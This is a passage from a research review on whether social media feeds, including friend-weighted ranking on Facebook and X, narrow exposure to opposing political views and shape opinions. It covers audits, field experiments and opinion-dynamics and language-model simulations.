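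Researchers often treat high density and reciprocity in a network as signs of an echo chamber. Density is the share of possible follows among an account's contacts that actually exist, and reciprocity is the share of follows that the other person returns. Here, denser and more reciprocal networks were also less politically uniform, so the structure of a network is a poor guide to the opinions in it.

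The retweet method also favored people who post very often. The typical person followed by a Republican account that grew this way tweeted 5,228 times a year, more than three times as often as the people real followers had chosen. Prolific users have more posts for friends to retweet, and each retweet gave the software another chance to pick them. These Republican accounts could have seen an average of 1,439 tweets about false or misleading election stories in the week of the vote, compared with 102 for those that took Twitter's suggestions. For Democratic accounts, how they grew made little difference.

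This is the most direct evidence for the third premise because it compares friends' endorsements with the platform's own choices. But it probably exaggerates the effect for ordinary users, because a campaigning Senate candidate retweets partisans, while the friends of someone who starts by following a cousin and a football club share many other things. The real followers fell between the two methods, as expected for people who use both. The audit also tested ways of choosing whom to follow and counted everything those people posted, so it doesn't show how friends' reactions would affect the ranking of posts in a feed.

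### When Facebook gave friends more weight

In January 2018, Facebook began to favor what it called "meaningful social interactions". It gave more prominence in the News Feed to posts shared by people close to the user and lowered the scores of posts from people further away in the network. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025) used the date of the change to estimate its effects.

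Shaw had monthly counts of how often users in five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative, had seen and shared each link. The aim was to measure how much one group's shares increased another group's views, and how quickly this effect faded with political distance. Popular articles complicate the task because they get many shares and many views anyway. Shaw therefore used one month's shares to predict the next month's views, after allowing for the views the article already had. In simplified form, the equation is:

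next month's views = *β* × this month's views + (*θ* − *χ* × distance) × this month's shares

Here *χ* is the measure of homophily, and *β* and *θ* are also estimated from the data. Suppose *θ* is 10 and *χ* is 1. A share by a very liberal user then adds ten views among other very liberal users and six among very conservative users, who are four steps away. If *χ* rises to 2, the share still adds ten views among very liberal users but only two among very conservative ones. This kind of homophily comes partly from the ranking system, since the platform can change it without changing who is friends with whom.

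Every monthly estimate of *χ* after the change was higher than every estimate before it. Shaw reports a 117 percent increase between the nine months before the change and the nine months after, but this seems to understate the increase. The underlying estimate is a rise of 1.17 in the logarithm of *χ*. If the logarithm is natural, *χ* more than tripled, since *e*^1.17 is about 3.2.

Shaw notes that the news users saw did not become more like-minded, although such a large change would be expected to make feeds more one-sided. The comparison is with what the same political groups saw before the change, so this is evidence against a simple version of the third premise. One possible reason is that people see news posts directly from outlets as well as through friends' shares. Meta had also added random noise to the data to protect privacy, which could hide a small shift.

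Sharing did become more partisan. How closely users' politics matched an outlet's became a stronger predictor of whether they shared its stories after seeing them. Shaw attributes this to people expecting a friendlier audience, which fits Marie and Petersen's finding that users share agreeable news partly to please like-minded followers. A ranking rule that favors friends may therefore change what friends share, even if it doesn't immediately change what people see.

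The reliability of popular news fell as well. Shaw compared shares for 35 large American outlets with ratings from a survey of the public. In the year after the change, shares rose by roughly a fifth for outlets rated below about the level of *USA Today* and fell by roughly a fifth for those rated above it. Visits to the outlets' own websites showed no similar split, which suggests that the cause was on Facebook. Facebook introduced a separate measure against distrusted sources at the same time, but Shaw argues that it mainly affected fringe sites outside the sample and finds no sign that their audiences moved to the 35 outlets.

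The design is weak because Facebook changed everyone's feed at once, leaving no comparable group of users with the old one. The estimates assume that nothing else shifted American news habits in early 2018, and the estimate for *χ* rests on 18 monthly figures. The direction of the estimates is still worth taking seriously, because the Twitter audit also found more misleading material where friends' endorsements had more influence, at least among Republicans. A network-weighted rule could make a feed less reliable without changing its political balance.

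### Algorithms that bring in opponents

A platform that ranks posts by predicted engagement has a reason to show people posts that annoy them, because annoyed people reply. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. They then asked the users to judge the two sets mixed together.

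The algorithm's tweets were more partisan than those in the newest-first set and more hostile to the reader's opponents or allies, each by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much tweets normally vary. Among political tweets, the algorithm's were angrier by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Users also said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the newest-first set. But more partisan tweets can come from either side, so these results alone don't show that the feed was more open to opponents.

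In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked only at posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow. In autumn 2024, 715 American users of X installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. They also rated the importance of 19 values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model identified the values expressed in each post, and the researchers compared the posts made by followed accounts with the posts the algorithm promoted.

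People on X had followed accounts that shared their values, but the algorithm tended to pick out the posts they would agree with less. The study measured this by correlating rankings of values, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 is perfect opposition. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in the posts available from followed accounts, but −0.15 with the values that the algorithm favored. The second figure was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and in a repeat of the study it was slightly positive for Republicans.

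Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the match was slightly negative. Only 6.8 percent of reactions were replies, but X's published code had given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is plausible but poorly tested, since the study recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, of which about 65 were replies if the percentage refers to the same records. A post can also clash with a reader's values without coming from the other party, as when a Democrat dislikes the tone of another Democrat's post.

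If the explanation is right, a network-weighted feed could be narrow or combative depending on which reactions it counts. A feed that counted only likes and reposts would mostly promote posts the user's friends agree with. One that counted replies too would also promote posts from opponents that had angered those friends. The second feed would show the user more cross-cutting content, but much of it would be there because someone wanted to argue with it.

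X has recently given more weight to friends in its ranking. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* describes a July 2026 change that made posts and replies more visible between people who follow each other. Nikita Bier, then the company's head of product, said that replies had felt like a "battleground" full of strangers. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier adds that X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. X has published no data to support this claim. If it is true, the change probably also reduced contact with political opponents, because many of the strangers who provoke angry replies hold opposing political views.

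### Conservatives and liberals in "For You"

X's algorithmic feed adds more posts from political opponents for some users than for others. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from Election Day in November 2024. The AI model GPT-4o controlled each account, following one of 14 invented personalities whose politics and demographics were based on survey and census data. It read posts and decided whether to like them, open the replies, follow the author or do nothing. Each account spent four sessions a day in the algorithmic "For You" feed and four in the newest-first "Following" feed.

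The table shows how much more or less common each kind of post was in "For You" than in "Following":

| Type of post | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | −1.4% (not significant) | −17.0% |
| All political | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Toxic | +80.3% | −4.0% (not significant) |
| Polarizing | +36.9% | +25.8% |

Left-leaning accounts saw more posts from their opponents in the algorithmic feed, and right-leaning accounts saw fewer. For left-leaning accounts, right-leaning posts rose by 22.3 percent as a share of all posts, including those about sport or cooking. Political posts as a whole rose by 18.1 percent, so the opposing share of political posts, the usual measure of cross-cutting content, grew by only about 4 percent of its former size (1.223 / 1.181 = 1.04). For right-leaning accounts, left-leaning posts fell by 17.0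 percent while political posts rose by 8.7 percent, so the opposing share shrank by about 24 percent (0.830 / 1.087 = 0.76).

A conservative who left "For You" for a newest-first feed could therefore see a larger share of opposing posts, even though that feed relies entirely on followed accounts. But GPT-4o had used X's suggestions to choose whom the study's accounts followed, so their networks were not ordinary social networks, and X influenced both feeds. All the accounts were also new, and the researchers had told the model to react to at least one post in five, which many real users would not do.

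Choosing posts without relying on friends doesn't guarantee a balanced feed. TikTok fills its "For You" feed almost entirely with algorithmic recommendations. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues ran 323 experiments with automated accounts and found a partisan slant in the feed.

### Adding posts and reordering them

"For You" differs from "Following" by adding posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reordering posts from accounts the user does follow. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison combines these two changes, which can have opposite effects.

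Suppose that 20 percent of the political posts in Ana's newest-first feed come from the other side. The platform starts ranking the same accounts by predicted engagement, and the share falls to 15 percent. It then gives half of the feed to strangers, 35 percent of whose political posts come from the other side. If *q* is the strangers' part of the feed, *r* is the opposing share among followed accounts after ranking, and *a* is the opposing share among strangers, then:

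opposing share = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q* × *a* = 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 35% = 25%

Reordering lowered Ana's exposure by 5 points, and posts from strangers raised it by 10. An auditor who compares the two feeds will report only the combined effect, a rise from 20 to 25 percent, and so will credit ranking with the strangers' contribution. The auditor's figure therefore can't show that Ana's exposure would fall to 15 percent if she switched to a feed with the same ranking but only her own contacts.

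The size of *q* varies between users and over time. *Twitter Thoughts For You* reports a count from one person's "For You" feed after X's 2026 change in favor of friends. Followed accounts supplied 37 percent of the first 300 items, up from 27 percent, so most of the items still came from elsewhere.

A researcher who has recorded both feeds can fairly easily separate the effect of selecting and reordering posts from followed accounts from the effect of adding posts by strangers. The researcher first removes the strangers' posts from the algorithmic feed and compares the rest with the posts that followed accounts made. Any difference comes from selection and reordering. Restoring the removed posts then shows the effect of adding them. The 2015 Facebook study and the 2026 study of values on X both measured selection among posts from the user's own connections. Their results differed, partly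 because the first measured political alignment and the second measured personal values.

Network-weighted feeds blur this division because friends can also introduce strangers, as in Facebook's friend bubbles. In the Twitter audit, both groups of accounts added people they did not yet follow. For the Republican accounts, the people friends had retweeted were much more likely to be on their own side than the people Twitter suggested. A network-weighted feed could therefore include many strangers but little disagreement.

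### Hiding by friends' flags

These studies all concern posts that a system promotes or people it suggests. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned users to a feed that hides what their friends flag. The claim that such a feed would remove more opposing posts than the alternatives therefore rests on studies of how people flag and on models such as Fay's.

The closest substitute is a simulation by Milli and colleagues. They took the roughly 20 tweets that each participant had judged and kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. This feed was less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Saying "no" to a tweet is similar to flagging it, so this result is a reason to expect flags to narrow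 a feed. But the participants judged tweets only for themselves, and they had few to choose from. Twitter had selected about half of the tweets for engagement, so few may have come from civil opponents.

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers could test there whether relying on the network narrows what people see. Northwestern Institute for Policy Research's *Detox for Social Media* describes an experiment that assigned 2,000 Republicans and Democrats to one of three ranking algorithms for two months around the 2024 election. Ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content. A similar experiment could use Bluesky's public blocks. One group's feed would hide accounts that at least three of a participant's contacts had blocked. Another group's feed would hide the same number of accounts, chosen by how many people across the platform had blocked them.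 The researchers would record every hidden post and compare how many came from each participant's political opponents. Because the blocks already exist, they wouldn't need to persuade participants' friends to flag anything. But they would learn less about flags on single posts, because a block hides everything a person writes.

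## Whether the narrowing grows over time

A filter that hides a third of opposing posts does much more damage if the loss grows every month than if it stays the same. The argument's fourth premise is that the loss persists or grows. The main reason to expect this is that feeds affect whom people follow and what they post, and later feeds draw on both.

### How one feed shapes the next

The loop works like this:

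1. The feed shows a user some posts and leaves out others.
2. The user likes some posts, follows authors they have just discovered, and unfollows or blocks authors who annoy them, more often if those authors are political opponents.
3. The platform's models take in these reactions, and the user's new contacts start supplying posts, likes and flags.
4. The next feed draws on the updated models and contacts.

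Suppose Fay, who has 10 opponents among her 50 contacts, replaces five contacts a month. She drops people at random and discovers new ones only through the contacts she already has, so 20 percent of the people she discovers are opponents. She follows allies three times as readily as opponents, roughly the ratio in Mosleh and colleagues' follow-back experiment. If *x* is the opposing share of the people she discovers, then:

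opposing share of new contacts = *x* / (*x* + 3 × (1 − *x*))

When *x* is 20 percent, only 7.7 percent of her new contacts are opponents. These new contacts then help determine whom she discovers the following month. After a year, opponents make up about 9 percent of her contacts, and the share keeps falling toward zero.

If half of the people Fay discovers come from outside her network and are evenly split between the two sides, the opposing share of her contacts levels off at about 13 percent, even though she is just as partisan as before. A feed that relies entirely on contacts is therefore more likely to keep narrowing than one that adds politically mixed strangers.

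The loop can also bring posts from a user's opponents into the feed. Ziv Epstein, who led the study of values on X, told 404 Media about a "feedback loop of outrage baiting", in which users reply angrily to posts and X's algorithm then shows them more similar posts. But Epstein called the study observational, so it can't establish that replying changed anyone's later feeds.

### A platform that reduces disagreement

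To estimate what such a loop does to opinions, researchers need a rule for how people influence one another. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, use the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which represents an opinion as a number from −1 to 1. Each person *i* has an innate opinion *s*ᵢ, which never changes, and an expressed opinion *z*ᵢ, which does. The strength of the tie between two people, *w*ᵢⱼ, represents how much they interact. At each step, everyone's expressed opinion becomes a weighted average of their own innate opinion and their contacts' expressed opinions:

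new *z*ᵢ = (*s*ᵢ + sum of *w*ᵢⱼ × *z*ⱼ) / (1 + sum of *w*ᵢⱼ)

Suppose Ana's innate opinion is 0.8, and she has ties of strength 1 to Ben, whose opinion is 0.6, and Cem, whose opinion is −0.4. Her expressed opinion becomes (0.8 + 0.6 − 0.4) / 3, or 0.33. The process repeats until opinions stop changing.

Chitra and Musco add a platform that adjusts the strength of ties, much as a feed does when it shows a user more of one friend and less of another. They assume that people engage more with content they agree with, so the platform tries to minimize disagreement:

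disagreement = sum over all ties of *w*ᵢⱼ × (*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ)²

The platform can't change the strengths by more than a set amount overall. It also has to keep each person's total the same, so it can't reduce disagreement just by making people interact less. After each adjustment, opinions settle again and the platform makes another.

If the platform raises Ana's tie with Ben to 1.8 and lowers her tie with Cem to 0.2, the disagreement across her two ties immediately falls from 0.61 to 0.24. At the next step, her opinion moves from 0.33 to 0.6, further from Cem's.

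The wider effect is easiest to calculate for two equal camps with innate opinions of 1 and −1. Let *a* be the total strength of each person's ties inside their camp and *c* the total strength of their ties to the other camp. Someone in the first camp settles at the opinion *z* that satisfies:

*z* = (1 + *a* × *z* − *c* × *z*) / (1 + *a* + *c*), which simplifies to *z* = 1 / (1 + 2*c*)

The ties inside the camp cancel out, so only contact with the other camp moderates people's opinions. Chitra and Musco measure polarization by adding up everyone's squared distance from the average opinion. Per person, the results are:

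| Strength of ties to the other camp | Opinions settle at | Polarization | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ±0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | ±0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | ±0.83 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| 0 | ±1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

If the platform cuts the ties between the camps from 2 to 1, disagreement first falls from 0.16 to 0.08. Opinions then drift apart, and disagreement rises to 0.22, higher than at the start. This gives the platform a reason to cut the ties again, and each cut increases polarization.

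Chitra and Musco ran the model on real networks of 548 Twitter users who discussed a 2013 election in Delhi and 556 Reddit users who posted about politics. When they let the platform change the tie strengths by up to half of their original overall size, polarization rose about 60-fold on the Twitter network and 700-fold on the Reddit network. The changes were meant to reduce disagreement, but on the Reddit network they increased it unless the platform could make even larger changes.

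These multiples are less alarming than they sound, because the model caps polarization and a 700-fold increase is possible only if the Reddit network began at less than 1/700 of the maximum. Chitra and Musco call this low-polarization state "fragile consensus". They prove that in large random networks with two camps, polarization follows the formula above up to a constant factor, so losing a few ties between the camps can greatly increase polarization.

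They also propose a remedy, in which the platform's objective includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared tie strengths. A person with a total strength of 10 spread equally over five contacts adds 20 to that sum, while a person with all 10 on one contact adds 100. The penalty therefore encourages the platform to spread attention over many contacts. With it, polarization rose by at most 4 percent on either network. Disagreement, which the platform tries to minimize, rose only slightly, by at most 5 percent.

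The model's most questionable assumption is that platforms try to reduce disagreement. X gave so much weight to replies that its algorithm may have increased it. The assumption better fits a feed based on friends' likes, which favors agreeable posts even if nobody intends it to. The model also keeps people's innate opinions fixed, so it leaves out lasting change. If the platform restored the original ties, everyone would return to their original opinions.

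### Separation before polarization

Real users also change whom they follow. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) simulates 500 users who each follow about 15 others and start with random opinions between −1 and 1. At each step, a user sees posts from followed accounts and up to ten recommended posts, ignores any that differ from their own opinion by 0.45 or more, and shifts their opinion part of the way toward the average of the rest. The user sometimes unfollows an account they disagree with and follows the author of a recommended post they agree with in its place. They also sometimes repost something they agree with instead of writing a new post.

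The researchers compared three ways of recommending posts. Random recommendation uses neither opinions nor social ties. Structure-based recommendation picks recent posts by people who share the most contacts with the user, and opinion-based recommendation picks the posts closest to the user's opinion.

They then tracked whether people with similar opinions became connected, which they call segregation, and whether opinions across the whole population split into distinct groups, which they call polarization. Either could come first, depending on whether users changed their opinions or their contacts faster. In two runs with random recommendation and the same rate of replacing contacts, polarization came first when users' opinions moved 5 percent of the way toward agreeable posts at each step, and segregation came first when they moved 0.5 percent.

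When users' opinions and contacts changed at comparable rates, opinion-based recommendation made segregation more likely to come first, while structure-based recommendation more typically led to polarization first. In some cases where opinions changed much faster than contacts, opinion-based recommendation had the opposite effect. If segregation comes first on a real platform, a survey of users' opinions could show little polarization even though their contacts were already splitting into separate groups.

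Reposting in the model resembles network-weighted visibility, because users see more of what their contacts endorse. Populations that segregated first almost always reached consensus eventually when there was no reposting, but a substantial share of them ended up polarized when there was. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to reposts amplifying small differences of opinion, which left groups of users stuck at separate positions. However, some of the separation follows from the model's rules, since simulated users never learn from a post they strongly disagree with and never drop a contact they agree with.

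### Simulated users built on language models

Newer simulations replace such rules with language models, which read posts and decide how to respond. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) gave 500 simulated users profiles based on an American election survey. The users could only write posts about news stories, repost and follow one another. GPT-4o-mini made their decisions over 10,000 steps in each of five runs.

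The users formed heavily partisan networks. The average E-I index was −0.84, which means about 92 percent of the ties it counted were between people on the same side. A tenth of the users had 75 to 80 percent of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than others. Larooij and Törnberg attribute these patterns to a loop between reposting and following, in which users discover new accounts when people they follow repost them, so partisan reposts lead to partisan follows.

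Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the software favored posts with many reposts, so their description of the platform as having no recommendation algorithm isn't quite right. But a variant that showed the newest outside posts instead was just as divided. It spread followers much more evenly but strengthened the link between partisanship and popularity. Showing users more posts from the other side also had little effect, because users still engaged mostly with posts from their own side. Favoring posts that scored highly for empathy and reasoning helped most, but about 87 percent of ties were still between users on the same side.

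Language models may exaggerate these divisions. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), which studies how the wording of simulated users' profiles drives polarization, cites work by Chang and colleagues. According to that work's title, language models create realistic network structures but "overestimate political homophily".

Results can also depend on the researchers' settings. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, simulated 100 users with fixed opinions about AI regulation on a fixed network and ran each version 30 times. They measured assortativity among users who interacted, and the share of interactions between users on the same side:

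| Setting changed | Assortativity | Same-side interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Feed of 5 posts | 0.247 | 54.2% |
| Feed of 10 posts | 0.277 | 56.8% |
| Network with less initial homophily | 0.142 | 46.2% |
| Network with more initial homophily | 0.287 | 53.8% |

Doubling the feed's length made interactions slightly more one-sided. A modest difference in initial homophily determined whether most interactions were between sides or within them, but real societies also differ in homophily, so this sensitivity is not a flaw in the simulation. Changing how much users remembered or how often they were active had no clear effect.

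Some changes that should make no difference had large effects. In a separate game about cooperation, Ye and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same personality as a paragraph or as a bulleted list, and the rate of cooperation differed by 76 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the difference was about 1 point. A result from one model and one way of writing profiles is therefore weak evidence about people.

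*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a failed attempt to reproduce a simulation in which showing users similar opinions strengthened echo chambers. In the reproduction, showing users similar opinions led to a final score of 0.382 on one measure of how much neighbors agree, lower than showing them random opinions (0.447) or opposing ones (0.412).

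In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, ordinary reposting and following are enough to divide a network of language-model users, even when outside posts appear in chronological order. But a simulation can't establish that the same mechanism divided a real network, or how quickly real feeds narrow. The conclusion can also depend heavily on the assumptions, since filtering kept mixed communities together in Törnberg's earlier model.

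Simulations are more credible when they have been compared with experiments on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) used 13,835 simulated users to test ways of increasing engagement with verified news. It compared the effect of one of these, adding news posts to feeds, with the result of a similar study of real people, and both effects were in the same direction. This agreement supports using the simulation to choose which changes to test on people first, but it does not validate the simulation's predictions about who will follow whom over several years.

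### When X users changed feeds

The best field evidence comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic feed or the newest-first following feed and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers could therefore study the effects of turning the algorithm on for some people and off for others:

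| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on following feed | Switched to algorithmic feed | Stayed on algorithmic feed | Switched to following feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

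People who switched to the algorithmic feed moved to the right on these questions and gave higher priority to issues Republicans emphasize, such as immigration and crime. Their overall shift on policy and current events was small (0.12 standard deviations) and appeared to come mainly from Republicans and independents. Turning the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on party identification or affective polarization.

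Turning the algorithm off also had no detectable effect on political attitudes, even though people saw different posts, including more from news outlets. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while users who left it kept following the accounts they already followed. The researchers suggest this also helps explain why an earlier experiment that turned off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no change in attitudes.

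The researchers then examined participants' following feeds, regardless of which feed they had been assigned. Among people who had originally used the following feed, conservative accounts supplied about 24 percent of the posts in the following feeds of those who spent seven weeks on the algorithmic feed, compared with about 15 percent for those who did not switch. The two groups' following feeds had not differed before the experiment. The estimate of the 9-point difference is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 participants in the whole study supplied feed data at the end.

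A following feed therefore inherits the effects of earlier recommendations. An auditor who uses it as a baseline for measuring filter bubbles in the algorithmic feed will miss any slant the two now share. This inheritance also affects efforts to take decisions about visibility away from companies. If X switched to a feed ranked by the reactions of people each user follows, some of those reactions would come from accounts that its old algorithm had recommended.

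The experiment supports the fourth premise's claim about persistence more than its claim about growth. Seven weeks is too short to show whether each round of new follows makes the next one more one-sided. The effect that persisted was also a shift to the right, which isn't the same as a narrowing. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats, which broadened what they saw, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents.

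The experiment also did not turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. Those who left the algorithmic feed had mostly been using it by default, whereas those who joined it had previously chosen to avoid it. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but people who choose their feed may also respond differently to it. A better test of persistence would move following-feed users to the algorithmic feed for several weeks, move half of them back, and keep recording which accounts they all follow and their opinions for months.

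### Posts written for the feed

Feeds can also change what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn "what travels" from which messages ranking rewards. Over time, this changes the posts available to everyone, including people whose own opinions the feed never affects.

Suppose an author writes five calm posts and five partisan ones a week, and the partisan posts get three times as many likes, so the author switches to eight partisan posts and two calm ones. A follower who reads everything in chronological order now sees 80 percent partisan posts from this author instead of 50 percent, although nothing has filtered the feed.

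Clementson makes this case in a commentary that mainly discusses misinformation and ranking by engagement, but the same reasoning applies to rules based on friends' reactions. If most of an author's followers are allies, posts that please allies will earn the most likes and reach the most people. Partisan sharing increased after Facebook gave friends more weight in 2018, though other changes that year could have contributed. Flags could add to the effect, since authors may stop writing posts that criticize their own side if they notice that these posts disappear from friends' feeds.

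Experiments that assign individual users to different feeds are badly suited to measuring how ranking changes what authors write. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, people on the following feed still read posts by authors whose other readers mostly used the algorithmic feed, so those authors had the same reasons as before to write for the algorithm. To detect a change, a platform would have to assign whole communities of authors and readers to different ranking rules and compare their posts several months later. Even then, the comparison would probably understate the effect, because communities overlap and authors would still get some likes from readers in other communities.

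## Whether narrower exposure changes opinions or hostility

The argument's fifth premise is that seeing fewer opposing posts harms readers. Even if a feed hid many of these posts for years, it would do little harm if readers' beliefs and feelings didn't depend on them. The possible harms include knowing less about the news, holding more extreme opinions on policy, feeling more hostile toward the other party, and believing more false claims. These outcomes can change separately. In Gauthier and colleagues' seven-week experiment on X, for example, switching to the algorithmic feed shifted some political opinions but had no detectable effect on affective polarization.

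### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

Meta and outside academics ran the largest tests on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election. They recruited consenting users, changed some of their feeds for about three months from late September, and surveyed them before and after the vote.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of them, the researchers lowered the ranking of all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning, including posts unrelated to politics.

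Andrew Guess and colleagues ran two other experiments. In one, some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users received newest-first feeds, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The other, described in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds.

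The table's figures come from Nyhan and colleagues for their experiment and from Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) for the other two. The last column is calculated from these figures and excludes sources that lean toward neither side.

| Facebook feed | Posts from like-minded sources | Posts from opposing sources | Opposing share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
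| Usual ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% | 28% |
| Like-minded sources ranked lower | 36.2% | 27.9% | 44% |
| Newest first | 48.1% | 18.7% | 28% |
| No reshared posts | 51.1% | 19.7% | 28% |

None of the three changes had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on polarization over policy issues. But only the experiment on like-minded sources is a good test of narrow exposure. The other two changes reduced posts from both sides and left the balance between them almost the same, so their results are weak evidence about filter bubbles.

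Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, including affective polarization, opinions on issues and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. Seven of the estimates were 0.03 or smaller. The eighth, for how consistently participants favored one side's candidates, was 0.056. It was not statistically significant and went in the opposite direction from what critics of filter bubbles would expect.

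The treatment was weaker than it appears from the percentages. On a typical day, participants saw about 51 fewer posts from like-minded sources but only about 16 more from opposing ones. Nyhan and colleagues estimate that about 7 percent of what a typical user saw was political. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* (Grossmann 2023), Guess put the figure at 13 or 14 percent for participants with the usual feed. If opposing sources posted about politics at similar rates, the experiment added only one or two political posts from those sources a day.

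### Knowledge and false beliefs

Guess and colleagues found that participants knew less about the news when reshares were removed from their Facebook feeds, though the researchers were unsure how far this would apply to all Facebook users. Reshares slightly increase the influence of a user's network on which posts the user sees, so the finding is evidence against the idea that such influence keeps people ignorant.

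Guess explains that most political news on Facebook arrives through reshares, and more of it comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares therefore removed more reliable news than misinformation. The removal had no detectable effect on how accurate participants thought various factual claims were.

Another experiment in the same project paid a random group of Facebook users $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. Iyer reports that their news knowledge fell by 0.098 standard deviations. They became slightly better at telling true statements from misinformation about topics such as COVID-19 and fraudulent ballots, but the 0.042 improvement was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. A similar experiment during France's 2022 presidential election, reported in *Facebook increases political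 knowledge, reduces well-being*, also found that people who left Facebook knew less about the news.

A feed based on friends' shares might therefore keep people well informed about events, even if it mostly shows them one side's account. That would depend on what their friends share. Shaw found that popular news on Facebook became less reliable after the company gave friends more weight in 2018.

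These experiments had little room to change belief in false claims. In Nyhan and colleagues' study, sources that Facebook had identified as repeatedly posting misinformation supplied only 0.76 percent of the posts in the usual feed, and the treatment reduced this to 0.55 percent, a drop of less than one post a day. A person in a network where such posts are common could respond differently.

### Objections to the 2020 experiments

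Critics object that three months is too short, since Facebook opened in 2004 and some participants may already have spent more than a decade forming opinions there. Guess accepts this limitation but says three months is long for an experiment on political communication. Nyhan and colleagues add that the effects did not vary with how long participants had been on Facebook. If years of use had already fixed people's opinions, newer users should have changed more. The researchers still recommend longer experiments and experiments on new users.

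Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the timing may also have hidden an effect, because people are hard to persuade late in a bitter campaign. But not everyone had made up their mind, since in the experiment that paid people to leave Facebook, about 20 percent of the comparison group reported voting differently from how they had said they would.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) raise a more specific objection in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They point out that Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, while the experiments were running. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent during a period that overlapped with the experiments.

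This matters most for the newest-first experiment. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the newest-first feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24 percent fall and applied throughout, the gap without them would have been only about 22 percent (1 − 0.591 / 0.76). The real adjustment is uncertain because the dates don't match exactly and the start dates of most of the measures aren't public. Guess and colleagues acknowledged that a different ranking system could have produced different results, but Bagchi and colleagues consider this insufficient because the ranking system changed during the experiment.

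The objection is weaker against the experiment on like-minded sources. Both groups used Facebook's ranked feed while the emergency measures were in force, so comparing them is still fair, but the result may not apply when Facebook is doing less to limit misinformation.

Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed to observe the collaboration between Meta and academic researchers, concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence. He nevertheless called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. Meta could not block publication, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

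### Adding opposing views

In *Exposure to Opposing Views can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians, commentators and organizations on the other political side. Republicans became more conservative in their policy opinions. Democrats became slightly more liberal, but that change was small enough to be due to chance.

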